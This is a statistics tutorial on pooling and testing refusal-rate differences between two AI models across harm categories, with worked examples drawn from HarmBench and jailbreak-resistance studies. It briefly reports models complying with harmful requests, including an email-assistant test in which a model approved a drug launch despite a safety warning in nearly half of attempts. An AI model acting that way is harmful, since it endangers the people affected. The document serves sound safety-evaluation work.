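If one model refuses 95% of prompts and the other refuses 85%, the probability that both refuse all five prompts in a category is 0.95⁵ × 0.85⁵ = 0.34. About a third of the categories should therefore be uninformative, and in 23% of such evaluations, at least five of the ten categories would be.

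If A refuses each prompt with probability 0.95, it refuses all 50 with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and the pooled odds ratio is then infinite. When A answers at least one prompt, the estimate depends heavily on how many it answers, because the expected number across all evaluations is only 2.5.

| Prompts that A answered | Share of evaluations | Average pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | infinite |
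| 1 | 20% | 9.3 |
| 2 | 26% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 22% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 14% | 2.1 |
| 5 or more | 10% | 1.5 |

The average of the finite estimates is about 4.4, a third higher than the true value. Individual estimates are not usually too high, since roughly half fall below 3.35, but the overestimates tend to be larger than the underestimates. When A answers two prompts instead of three, the average estimate rises by 1.5, and when it answers four, the average falls by only 0.8. A count near zero in the denominator can make the odds ratio arbitrarily large, but the ratio can't fall below zero.

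The same bias exists in a single table. In *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test*, Liu (2026) repeatedly drew samples of 100 people from an artificial population with an odds ratio of 3.36, leaving out samples with a zero count. The estimates from 50,000 samples averaged 3.76, which is 12% too high. The sample size and odds ratio are almost the same as for models A and B, but the bias is much smaller because the rarest of the four combinations made up 14% of the population. In the refusal example, the rarest combination, an answer from A, makes up only 2.5% of all responses.

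Averages of this kind leave out the infinite results. In *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies*, Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that when a statistical method fails on a data set, the failure is a result, not a missing value to fill in. They explain that researchers who compare methods and discard these data sets learn only how well a method performs when it doesn't fail. Here the discarded evaluations are those in which A refused every prompt. B answered several prompts in nearly all of them, so they contain some of the clearest evidence of a difference.

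Wünsch and colleagues recommend studying what people would do in practice when a method fails, such as switching to a fallback. An evaluator can likewise decide in advance what to report if the odds ratio is infinite. The risk difference is a natural choice because it can always be calculated. If A refuses 50 of 50 prompts and B refuses 42 of 50, the difference is 16 percentage points. Penalised, exact and Bayesian methods can also provide limits or finite estimates for the odds ratio.

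### Adding half a refusal to every count

A traditional remedy for zero counts is to add 0.5 to all four cells of the table. (This is different from the continuity correction in the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test.) The addition makes little difference in one large table, but it can hide most of the effect in a pooled analysis of small tables, because it adds one invented refusal and one invented answer to every table, each split evenly between the two models.

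In the running example, each category has 12 real answers and would gain two invented ones, one refusal and one answer:

| Category | ad before | bc before | ad after | bc after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Cybercrime | 15 | 3 | 19.25 | 5.25 |
| Fraud | 16 | 4 | 20.25 | 6.25 |
| Harassment | 12 | 0 | 16.25 | 2.25 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 3 | 19.25 | 5.25 |
| **Sum** | **58** | **10** | **78.25** | **22.25** |

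The category totals are equal, so they cancel, and the pooled odds ratio falls from 5.8 to 3.5. The violence category, which contained no information about the odds ratio, now pulls it towards 1. The odds ratio falls proportionally further when every prompt is its own stratum, from 5 to 1.8 for the paired data, because each stratum holds two real answers and two invented ones.

Adding more small categories would not fix this. For the models that refuse 95% and 85% of prompts, with five prompts per model in each category, the corrected estimate approaches about 1.84 as the number of categories grows, but the true value is 3.35. Breslow found that the empirical logit estimator, which adds 0.5 to each count and then averages the logarithms of the separate odds ratios, also fails to converge to the true value when the strata are small.

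The Mantel-Haenszel formula rarely needs the 0.5 correction, because it is undefined only if the sum of bc/n over all categories is zero. Some software applies the correction automatically, particularly software for combining separate studies, so an evaluator should check the settings before trusting a pooled figure.

### What an uninformative category leaves out

Leaving out a category in which both models refused every prompt does not bias the odds ratio. If each model gets five prompts and the total number of refusals is known to be ten, each model must have refused all five, whether the odds ratio is 1 or 100. The split between the models therefore provides no further information about the odds ratio.

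The pooled odds ratio leaves out categories where both models refuse every prompt, so it doesn't show how often the models behave alike. If two models refuse everything in eight of ten categories, the ratio describes only the other two.

An uninformative category is also weak evidence that the models are alike. In the violence category of the running example, A and B both refused six of six prompts. The observed difference is zero, but Newcombe's method gives a 95% interval from −39 to 39 percentage points, so the evaluator cannot conclude that the models refuse violence prompts at the same rate. It helps to report the number of informative categories next to the pooled odds ratio.

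### Checking whether the pooled test is reliable

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test relies on a chi-squared approximation, and in 1980 Nathan Mantel and Joseph Fleiss published a rule for deciding whether there are enough data for it. The rule requires that, given the number of refusals in each category, A's total number of refusals could have been at least a certain distance above its expected value and at least the same distance below it. *Multiscale Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Scanning for Conditional Dependency* (Kang, Mao and Ma, 2026) gives that distance as 5.

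In cybercrime, for example, the two models refused eight times in total. Each model was given only six prompts, so A must have refused at least two and at most six.

| Category | Refusals by both models | Lowest possible for A | Expected for A | Highest possible for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cybercrime | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Fraud | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Harassment | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
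| Misinformation | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Sum** | **40** | **12** | **20** | **28** |

The expected total is 20, and the possible range is 12 to 28. The expected total is eight away from each limit, so the running example passes.

A shortcut works if both models answer the same number of prompts in each category. The evaluator counts the rarer outcome in each category, refusal or compliance, and checks that the counts add up to at least ten. In the running example, the sum is 0 + 4 + 6 + 2 + 4 = 16. For matched pairs, the same rule requires at least ten discordant pairs, and the example has 12.

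High refusal rates make the check hard to pass, because passing depends more on how many prompts drew the less common response than on how many prompts the category contains. If two models have true refusal rates of 95% and 85% and each receives 50 prompts, the expected number of answered prompts is 2.5 + 7.5 = 10, right at the threshold. About 45% of such evaluations would fail the check, despite collecting 100 responses each.

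Even when the data pass the check, the evaluator still has to choose whether to use a continuity correction. In the running example, the p-value is 0.015 without the correction and 0.034 with it. Counting every way the refusals could have fallen within the categories gives an exact p-value of 0.030. The corrected p-value is close to this, while the uncorrected one is half as large and closer to the mid-p value of 0.018. An evaluator who wants a strict guarantee against false alarms should therefore use the correction or the exact calculation, and one who prefers the mid-p approach can leave the correction out.

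### Simulations of the test in small trials

A recent simulation supports the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test in small samples. Glimm (2026), in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect*, simulated clinical trials with 100 or 200 patients in four or eight unequal strata, the smallest with an expected size of four patients. Glimm ran each setting 100,000 times, applying the test without a continuity correction at a one-sided threshold of 2.5%.

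When there was no true difference on average, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test gave false positives in 2.30% to 2.62% of trials, very close to the target. A Wald test, which divides the estimated difference by a standard error calculated from the observed rates in each group and stratum, gave them in 2.69% to 4.03% of trials and did worst with 100 patients in eight strata and unequal group sizes. The Wald test has the same problem as the interval of zero width. If all the patients in a small group have the same outcome, the formula p(1 − p) gives a variance of zero, and the test is calculated as if the rate were known exactly. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test largely avoids this by combining the two groups within each stratum before estimating the variance.

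Glimm also shows that if the two groups make up the same proportions of every stratum, the test's gap between observed and expected counts is proportional to the difference between the groups' overall rates. In the running example, A's four extra refusals correspond to its lead of 27 percentage points. With equal numbers in both groups, the test can validly assess in large samples whether the average difference across strata is zero, even if the difference varies in size or direction between strata.

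The trials with 100 patients are close in size to an evaluation with 50 prompts and two models. But the response rates in Glimm's control groups ranged from 15% to 50%, so the rarer outcome occurred about 33 times in 100. When two models refuse 95% and 85% of prompts, the rarer outcome is an answer, and it occurs about ten times in 100. The good results are therefore weaker evidence for evaluations in which both models refuse nearly every prompt than for those in which they answer many of them.

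### Simulations with very rare events

*Analysis of multicenter clinical trials with very low event rates* (Kim, Troxel and colleagues, 2020) addresses a problem closer to that second situation. It starts from a trial in which 6,006 smokers at 54 companies received one of five forms of support, and only 80 stopped smoking for six months. The companies were the strata, and many had no successes. In a refusal evaluation, the rare event would be compliance.

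The researchers simulated trials with 200 to 5,000 participants in 5, 50 or 100 centres, with event rates of 2%, 5% or 10% in the control group, and ran each combination 5,000 times. They compared five methods, including Mantel-Haenszel and a random-intercept model, a form of logistic regression that assumes the differences between centres follow a bell curve. With a 2% event rate in the control group and 500 participants or fewer, all five methods gave biased odds ratios and had little chance of detecting a real effect. With 200 participants, a 2% rate means about four events, which is too few for any formula to give a reliable estimate.

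In the other settings, Kim and colleagues generally preferred the random-intercept model and advised against Mantel-Haenszel, citing bias, low power and too few false alarms, but their results support a milder conclusion. With five centres, an event rate of 10% and no true difference, the Mantel-Haenszel test had a false-alarm rate of 3.0% with 200 participants and 4.2% with 5,000, against a target of 5%. The R function they used applies a continuity correction by default, which probably explains much of the shortfall, since Glimm's uncorrected version of the test stayed near its target. With 100 centres and 1,000 participants, Mantel-Haenszel detected a real effect 78.0% of the time and the random-intercept model 80.7%. Kim and colleagues also generated their data from a random-intercept model, which they acknowledge probably favours that model.

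They also objected that Mantel-Haenszel often failed to produce a result. It worked in only 2.44% of simulated trials with 500 participants in 100 centres of varying size. The formula is not iterative, so it cannot fail to converge. But the R function stops with an error if any stratum contains just one observation, and the chance that no centre has exactly one participant is about 3% in this setting. With 1,000 participants, that chance is about 96%, and the method worked in 95.94% of trials, so this restriction in the software seems to explain most of the failures. This error cannot occur in an evaluation where both models answer at least one prompt in every category.

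Kim and colleagues also state that the method excludes a centre if everyone in one treatment group has the same outcome. However, their formula excludes a centre only if everyone in both groups has the same outcome, which is why the harassment category still counted in the running example.

The smoking trial itself shows how little the omission of uninformative strata can matter. The Mantel-Haenszel comparisons used between 27% and 71% of the participants, because the other companies had no successes in either group. The odds ratios compare each form of support with free e-cigarettes:

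| Form of support | Share of participants used by Mantel-Haenszel | Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio | Random-intercept odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 27% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Free cessation aids | 37% | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Rewards plus free aids | 62% | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Redeemable deposit plus free aids | 71% | 2.96 | 2.97 |

Three of the four pairs of odds ratios nearly agree. In the fourth, for free cessation aids, the researchers appear to have entered the two groups in reverse order, since 1 ÷ 1.95 is 0.51. The raw counts also support the lower figure, because 0.5% of the smokers with free aids stopped smoking, compared with 1.0% of those with e-cigarettes. With that row corrected, Mantel-Haenszel gives almost the same odds ratios as a model that uses every participant, even though it left out nearly three-quarters of the participants in one comparison.

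## Testing whether the effect differs between categories

Suppose that model A refuses five of six prompts in one category and model B refuses one, while in a second category B refuses five of six and A refuses one. The odds ratio is 25 in the first category and 1/25 in the second. The pooled odds ratio is (25/12 + 1/12) ÷ (1/12 + 25/12) = 1, and the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel statistic is zero. An evaluator who saw only the pooled figures would conclude that the models behave alike, although their refusal rates differ sharply in both categories.

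In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on a Bengali safety benchmark of 879 prompts in 17 harm categories and recorded how often the answers were partly or fully harmful. About 57% of the prompts mention a real incident in Bangladesh, for example by naming a person or giving the date of an event, and the rest describe the same kind of harm in general terms. Overall, mentioning a real incident raised the rate of harmful answers by only 0.8 percentage points, which was far from significant. But it raised the rate significantly in six categories, by as much as 29.4 points for communal violence, and lowered it significantly in four, including acid and burn attacks (16.3 points) and food adulteration (16.2 points).

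Islam and colleagues suggest that naming a real case makes a request about organised crime look like journalism, but makes a request about an identifiable victim look more harmful. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and some of the comparisons depend on very few prompts. About 90% of the 52 prompts on acid and burn attacks name a real case, so only about five do not. Eighteen models responded to each of those five, but a few unusual prompts could still account for much of the difference.

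### Three tests of homogeneity

A homogeneity test checks whether the odds ratios in the categories differ by more than chance would explain. *Frequentist analysis of basket trials with one-sample Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (2023) names the Breslow-Day test, published in 1980, as the one that researchers often use alongside the Mantel-Haenszel method. It has four steps:

1. Take the pooled odds ratio, which is 5.8 in the running example.
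2. In each category, keep the totals fixed and find the split of refusals that would give an odds ratio of exactly 5.8. The ten harassment refusals would split into 5.636 for A and 4.364 for B.
3. Square the gap between A's actual and fitted refusals, and divide it by a variance. The variance is 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the four fitted counts.
4. Add up the results and compare the sum with a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of informative categories minus one.

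| Category | A's refusals | Fitted refusals | Variance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 5 | 5.078 | 0.513 | 0.012 |
| Fraud | 4 | 4.240 | 0.622 | 0.092 |
| Harassment | 6 | 5.636 | 0.266 | 0.499 |
| Misinformation | 3 | 3.078 | 0.513 | 0.012 |
| **Sum** | | | | **0.615** |

With three degrees of freedom, the statistic would have to exceed 7.81 to be significant at the 0.05 level. A value of 0.615 gives a p-value of 0.89.

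Robert Tarone showed in 1985 that this statistic is slightly too large, because the fitted refusals do not add up exactly to A's actual total. His correction squares the difference between the two totals, divides it by the sum of the variances and subtracts the result from the statistic. In the running example, the fitted total is 18.03 and the actual total is 18, so the correction is only 0.0005.

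The chi-squared approximation is doubtful when fitted counts are this low. Marvin Zelen's 1971 exact test avoids it by listing every way the refusals could have been distributed, given the totals in each category and A's total refusals across all categories. The probability of each arrangement is proportional to the number of ways it can arise, multiplied by the common odds ratio raised to the power of A's total refusals. That total is the same in every arrangement, so the odds ratio factor cancels and the evaluator doesn't need to know its value. The p-value is the total probability of all arrangements that are no more likely than the observed one.

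The running example has 31 possible arrangements. The observed one is the most likely, with a probability of 25%, so the p-value is 1. In the example with two opposite categories, the exact p-value is 0.010 and the Breslow-Day p-value is 0.001. Both tests detect the reversal, but the Breslow-Day approximation overstates the evidence by making the p-value about ten times too small.

All three methods treat the two models' answers as independent. If both models answered the same prompts, the evaluator can instead test whether the discordant pairs split the same way in every category. In the running example, they split 3 to 1 in both cybercrime and fraud, and 2 to 0 in both harassment and misinformation. Only B refused in 2 of the 12 discordant pairs, and there are 66 ways to choose those 2 pairs. The observed result, one in cybercrime and one in fraud, is again the most likely, so this p-value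 is also 1.

### Why small evaluations rarely detect a difference

A's lead could differ between categories despite these high p-values. The approximate 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 73 in cybercrime and from 0.36 to 44 in fraud. The data are therefore consistent with a large lead for A in one of these categories and a lead for B in the other.

With six prompts per model in each of two categories, the difference between the two log odds ratios has a standard error of at least √(8/3) ≈ 1.63, the value when each model refuses half the prompts. Even in this best case, a rough calculation shows that one odds ratio would have to be about 25 times the other for a 95% interval to exclude equality. With 50 prompts per model in each category, the factor falls to about three.

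Dividing the same prompts into more categories makes it harder to detect a difference in effect between them. Each category has fewer answers, and the extra degrees of freedom raise the chi-squared threshold for significance at the 5% level from 3.84 with two informative categories to 16.92 with ten.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they combine a few small trials. Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Interval estimation of the overall treatment effect in a meta-analysis*, simulated sets of two to four trials with 20 to 30 patients in each group and an event rate of 5% to 15% among the controls. They compared 15 ways of estimating how much the true effects vary between trials and found none reliable. When the true effects were identical, most methods still gave estimates above zero, and when the effects varied a lot, chance differences within the trials tended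 to hide the variation. The study did not examine the Breslow-Day test, but its groups were at least four times as large as a category of five prompts.

Whether the overall result is significant can depend on how much variation between trials a method estimates. Pateras and colleagues reanalysed four trials of treatments for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. A Mantel-Haenszel analysis had found that patients on one treatment were less likely to stop it early, with a risk ratio (one risk divided by the other) of 0.14 and an interval from 0.05 to 0.36. The result was no longer significant under methods that estimated more variation between the trials.

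An evaluator shouldn't use a homogeneity test to decide whether pooling is safe, because the result will usually be non-significant in small categories whether or not the effects differ. A significant result does suggest that they differ.

### What the pooled value means when effects differ

The pooled risk difference is easy to interpret even if the effect differs between categories. *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* (2024) shows that it still estimates a weighted average of the differences in each category. When both models answer the same prompts, each category's weight is its share of the prompts. A's average lead of 27 points is weighted this way.

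Calculating the confidence interval takes more care than calculating the estimate, because the default variance formula in the statistical software SAS assumes the same risk difference in every stratum. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) recommends a modified formula when the differences vary and the researcher wants to generalise beyond the people in the trial.

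The pooled odds ratio is also an average, but its weights depend on how the models behaved rather than on how much the evaluator cares about each kind of harm. *Analysis of odds, probability, and hazard ratios* (2019) shows that it still converges to a definite value as the data grow, even when the odds ratios differ. Each category's weight is its bc/n term from the pooled formula, so a category counts most when A answers many of its prompts and B refuses many. In the example with two opposite categories, the odds ratio of 1/25 gets 25 times the weight of the odds ratio of 25, which is why the result is exactly 1.

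Statisticians disagree about whether to report a summary effect when the effect differs between categories. Keiding and Clayton recount that Mantel and Haenszel regarded any summary as a weighted average and said that researchers could choose the weights by precision or by importance. On this view, it is legitimate to summarize unequal effects, just as it is to report the average income of a country where incomes are unequal.

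Others have argued that reporting a single figure assumes the effect is the same in every stratum. Kilpatrick, who worked on death rates, advised in 1962 that researchers test for heterogeneity before using any summary index, where possible. He warned that without enough data for the test, conclusions from the index alone "may apply to none of the individuals studied". Kalton wrote in 1968 that an estimate is meaningful only if the difference is practically constant across strata, but accepted a looser standard for a significance test.

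Sander Greenland's 1982 objection was specifically to the odds ratio, because the numerator and denominator of the Mantel-Haenszel formula are not averages of anything meaningful in a population. He saw an advantage in Olli Miettinen's alternative, which averages the odds on each side with chosen weights and then divides one average by the other. That index is easier to interpret when effects differ, but it is unstable in small strata. It cannot be calculated for the running example because A answered no harassment prompts, so its odds there are infinite.

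For refusal data, the objections apply more strongly to the odds ratio than to the risk difference. An evaluator can report an average risk difference with stated weights even when categories differ, since it describes what happened on that set of prompts. A pooled odds ratio is mainly useful when the categories look broadly similar. In either case, readers need the counts for each category because the average can hide differences between them.

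### Two constitutions compared on HarmBench

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) provide a real example in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. They trained models by Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises answers according to written principles, and the revised answers become training data. Their Virtuous Agent (VA) follows principles drawn from Aristotle's ethics. It evaluates each instruction and refuses requests it judges harmful. Their Subordinate Agent (SA) follows principles based on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave". It accepts goals set by humans and treats obedience as its role.

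The researchers tested both versions of Mistral-Large, an openly available model, on 300 HarmBench requests and published each version's compliance rate in each category. One request changes a category's rate by at least 1.5 percentage points, so only one count fits each published percentage. These counts add up to 42 for VA and 62 for SA, which match the published overall rates of 14.0% and 20.7%.

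In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means that SA complied more often. The last column gives each category's weight in the pooled odds ratio.

| Category | Requests | VA complied | SA complied | Odds ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 9 | 24 | 3.6 | 22.5% |
| Harassment | 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.9% |
| Other harmful | 22 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |
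| Illegal activities | 65 | 1 | 7 | 7.7 | 3.5% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 29 | 29 | 1 | 62.6% |
| **All** | **300** | **42** | **62** | **1.78 (pooled)** | **100%** |

The pooled odds ratio is 1.78 (95% interval 1.10 to 2.87), compared with 1.60 when calculated from the totals. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test gives a p-value of 0.017, or 0.023 with the continuity correction. SA therefore complies more often overall, but the increase comes from only two categories. It complied with 15 more cybercrime requests and six more requests about illegal activities, but one fewer harassment request, for a net increase of 20.

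The pooled odds ratio of 1.78 doesn't describe any of these categories well. Misinformation, where the two models complied equally often, has nearly two-thirds of the weight, while illegal activities, which has the highest odds ratio, has less than 4%. The average risk difference of 6.7 points likewise combines gaps of 22 points in cybercrime, 9 in illegal activities and 0 in misinformation.

The Breslow-Day statistic is 9.58 with four degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.048. Tarone's correction barely changes the result. The evidence that the odds ratios differ is weak, because 1.79 of the 9.58 comes from harassment, where the two models complied with only one request in total. Without that category, the p-value is 0.050.

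All these calculations ignore the pairing, because the published percentages don't show which requests each model answered. In misinformation, VA and SA might have complied with the same 29 requests or with 29 entirely different ones.

Del Pinal and colleagues also trained VA and SA versions of two other models, so we can check whether the pattern repeats. The table gives compliance rates on HarmBench. For Mistral-7B, it shows the versions with the most training on general safety.

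| Base model | All: VA | All: SA | Cybercrime: VA | Cybercrime: SA | Misinformation: VA | Misinformation: SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.5% | 18.8% | 1.9% | 19.2% | 5.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9.3% | 15.4% | 19.7% | 17.2% | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-Large | 14.0% | 20.7% | 13.4% | 35.8% | 44.6% | 44.6% |

SA complied more often than VA overall for all three models, but the largest gap was in misinformation for the first two and in cybercrime for the third. The Qwen version of SA complied slightly less than VA in cybercrime. These differences between models may be real, since the researchers used different training mixes and judges for each, but they are still a reason to trust the overall direction more than the pattern across categories.

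### Testing each category separately

Many evaluators skip the homogeneity test and look for categories where the difference is significant. In small categories they usually use Fisher's exact test, which gave a p-value of 0.30 when comparing the two model versions on fraud prompts.

In the running example, the p-values from Fisher's test are 0.55 for cybercrime, 0.55 for misinformation, 0.57 for fraud and 0.45 for harassment. None is close to significant, although the exact pooled p-value is 0.030.

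To show that an effect differs between two categories, an evaluator has to compare the two effects directly. Finding that one is significant and the other isn't does not show that they differ. For the two versions of Mistral-Large, the published p-value is 0.003 for cybercrime and 0.062 for illegal activities, but the odds ratio is higher for illegal activities. The illegal activities result is less certain because the models complied with only eight of those requests in total.

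Running separate tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Fisher's test has a lower rate with tiny samples, at most 2.1% with five prompts per model, but ten such tests still have up to about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm.

Sture Holm's correction, from 1979, limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%:

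1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests.
3. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails, and treat it and all larger ones as non-significant.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related. Suppose there is no true difference in k of the categories. The first false alarm can occur only while at least k tests remain, so its p-value must be no higher than 0.05 ÷ k. The chance that any of the k p-values is that low is at most k × 0.05 ÷ k = 5%. Holm's correction is never stricter than the simpler method of dividing 0.05 by the total number of tests and using that threshold for every p-value.

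Islam and colleagues applied it to six comparisons of language and writing style, and all six remained significant. The largest difference was between formal and colloquial Bengali. Models gave partly or fully harmful answers 17 percentage points more often when a request was written like a newspaper investigation than like a casual message.

Del Pinal and colleagues state that they did not correct their category tests for multiple comparisons, so readers can apply Holm's correction to the published p-values. With six categories, the threshold is 0.05 ÷ 6 = 0.0083 for the smallest p-value and 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.010 for the second smallest.

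| Base model | Smallest p-value | Second smallest | Significant after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.00002 (misinformation) | 0.011 (cybercrime) | Misinformation |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.064 (misinformation) | 0.115 (illegal activities) | None |
| Mistral-Large | 0.003 (cybercrime) | 0.062 (illegal activities) | Cybercrime |

The cybercrime result for Mistral-7B narrowly misses its significance threshold. For Qwen, no individual category's result is significant even without a correction, although the overall difference has a p-value of 0.029.

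These categories contained between 18 and 67 requests. With five prompts per model in each of ten categories, no category could pass Holm's first threshold, whatever the models did. Suppose that A refuses all five prompts in a category and B refuses none, which is the most extreme result possible. Five refusals can fall among ten answers in 252 ways, and only two of these give all five to one model, so the p-value is 2 ÷ 252 = 0.008. This is above Holm's first threshold of 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005.

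With six prompts per model, a split of six to zero has a p-value of 0.002 and would pass the corrected threshold, but six to one has a p-value of 0.015 and would not. Tarone's 1990 method makes the correction less strict by not counting categories whose totals rule out a low p-value, such as one in which both models refused everything, because they can't produce a false alarm. If no more than six of the ten categories had exactly five refusals, the method would raise the threshold to at least 0.0083, and a split of five to zero with five prompts per model would pass. Even then, a category of that size could pass only if one model refused every prompt and the other refused none. An evaluator who cares most about one category should name it in advance, which avoids the correction, and give it more prompts. Partial pooling, which draws each category's estimate towards the average, is an alternative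 to testing the categories separately.

### Comparing categories within one model

When an evaluator compares two categories within one model, the prompts also differ, and one set may be milder. Sending the same prompts again cannot rule this out.

Another test by Del Pinal and colleagues gives an extreme example. A model works as a company's email assistant and receives an order to approve something dangerous. The Qwen version of VA approved a drug launch despite a safety warning in 48.3% of 240 attempts, but approved the release of contaminated food in only 1.7% of 240. Chance cannot explain the gap between these two scenarios, but because each percentage comes from a single scenario, the result does not show that the model is less careful about medicines than about food.

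In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 small models on five questions in each of 14 risk categories. They used 12 methods, including plain requests, so each category produced thousands of answers. But they calculated confidence intervals with the question as the unit, which left only four degrees of freedom per category, and the intervals for the share of harmful answers were 26.5 percentage points wide on average. Testing more models or attacks would have made the estimates for those five questions more precise, but would not have shown how models respond to other questions in the category.

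An interval of that width implies a standard error of about 4.8 points. Two such categories would have to differ by about 16 points to be significantly different, before correcting for the 91 possible pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their category results as coarse trends and don't rely on the order of neighbouring categories. They separate a high group, where at least 50% of answers were harmful, from a low group, where fewer than 35% were. The high group includes illegal activity and fraud, and the low group includes hate speech and health advice.

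Testing a second model on the same prompts makes the comparison between categories fairer. If the fraud prompts happen to be mild, both models will probably refuse fewer of them, and much of that effect cancels when the evaluator compares the difference between the models' refusal rates on fraud with the difference on hate speech. The cancellation is only partial, because the wording of a few prompts may affect one model more than the other.

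## Other estimators for small categories

The Mantel-Haenszel method also has a version for the risk difference, which Sander Greenland and James Robins proposed in 1985. Other estimators still use the odds ratio but work better with very low counts, or give an estimate for each category.

### The Mantel-Haenszel risk difference

The estimate is a weighted average of the gaps within categories:

Σw(p_A − p_B) ÷ Σw, where w = n_A × n_B ÷ (n_A + n_B)

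Here p_A and p_B are the two models' refusal rates in a category, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of prompts they received. In the running example every category has six prompts per model, so every weight is 36 ÷ 12 = 3. The gap is zero in violence and one third in each of the other four categories:

(3 × 0 + 4 × 3 × 1/3) ÷ 15 = 4/15, or 26.7 percentage points

These weights depend only on how many prompts each model received, unlike the bc/n weights in the pooled odds ratio. The violence category therefore keeps a fifth of the weight, and its zero gap lowers the average from 33.3 points to 26.7. Adding a sixth category in which both models always refuse would reduce the estimate and its standard error by the same proportion, so the evidence for a difference would be just as strong.

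The original variance formula is

Σw²[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B] ÷ (Σw)²

For the running example, it gives a standard error of 9.8 points and a 95% interval from 7 to 46 points. The interval is slightly too narrow because p(1 − p) calculated from n prompts underestimates the true variance by one part in n on average, or a sixth with six prompts. *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Qiu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n inside the brackets. This raises the standard error to 10.7 points and widens the interval, which then runs from 6 to 48 points.

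The correction was tested on simulated trials with 200 to 500 patients. In the settings with small strata, each stratum had 13 to 17 patients, close to the 12 answers per category in the running example, but there were at least 15 strata. In the trials with 500 patients, the corrected intervals contained the true weighted average about 95% of the time, whether or not the effect varied between strata. Two methods that assume the same difference in every stratum gave intervals that were too wide when the differences varied strongly, with coverage of around 97.5%.

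Qiu and colleagues also give a longer formula for estimating the average effect in a whole population of patients. It accounts for chance variation in how many patients fall into each stratum. An evaluator who decides in advance to send six prompts per category has no such variation and can use the shorter formula. Neither formula works if each prompt is its own stratum, because every p(1 − p) is then zero.

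Their theory also shows that if the effect varies between strata, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test can have the wrong false-alarm rate as a test of whether the average difference is zero. Glimm's more favourable result for equal groups is compatible with this. When both models answer the same number of prompts in a category, the test's variance exceeds the correct variance by an amount proportional to the square of the true gap, so any error makes the test conservative.

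Methods based on the risk difference are less reliable in much smaller trials. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* compared ten methods on simulated trials with 30 to 150 patients in four strata and a 20% response rate in the control group, using 50,000 data sets for each of 45 settings. With 30 patients, tests based on the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference produced clearly too many false positives, and their confidence intervals missed the true difference too often. The correction by Qiu and colleagues made almost no difference. The problem had largely disappeared by 120 patients. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test kept its false positive rate close to the 5% target at every sample size.

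An evaluator with 60 answers can therefore report the risk difference and its interval, but should take the p-value from the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. They should not rely on an interval that barely excludes zero. None of the ten methods made up for a lack of data. The chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points was about 10% with 30 patients and 60% with 150.

### The exact conditional odds ratio

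The confidence interval for the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is approximate and becomes unreliable when one outcome is rare. Exact conditional estimation avoids the approximation by treating the row and column totals in each table as fixed.

In cybercrime, the two models refused eight times in total. Let B's odds of refusal be o and A's be ψ × o, where ψ is the odds ratio. The probability that A refuses x prompts and B refuses 8 − x is proportional to

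C(6, x) × C(6, 8 − x) × (ψo)^x × o^(8 − x)

where C(6, x) is the number of ways to choose x prompts from six. The powers of o multiply to o⁸ for every possible split, so o cancels when the evaluator compares only splits with eight refusals. This removes the category intercept, and the analyst never has to estimate how readily the models refuse cybercrime prompts. Only ψ remains:

| A's refusals | B's refusals | Ways | Probability if ψ = 1 | Probability if ψ = 5 |
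|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5 | 120 | 24% | 2% |
| 4 | 4 | 225 | 45% | 18% |
| 5 | 3 | 120 | 24% | 49% |
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 3% | 31% |

The evaluator combines such tables for all five categories and finds the value of ψ that makes A's actual total of 24 refusals most probable. That value is 4.9. Violence has only one possible split, so it does not affect the estimate. If each prompt is its own stratum, the same method gives the ratio of the discordant counts, 10 ÷ 2 = 5.

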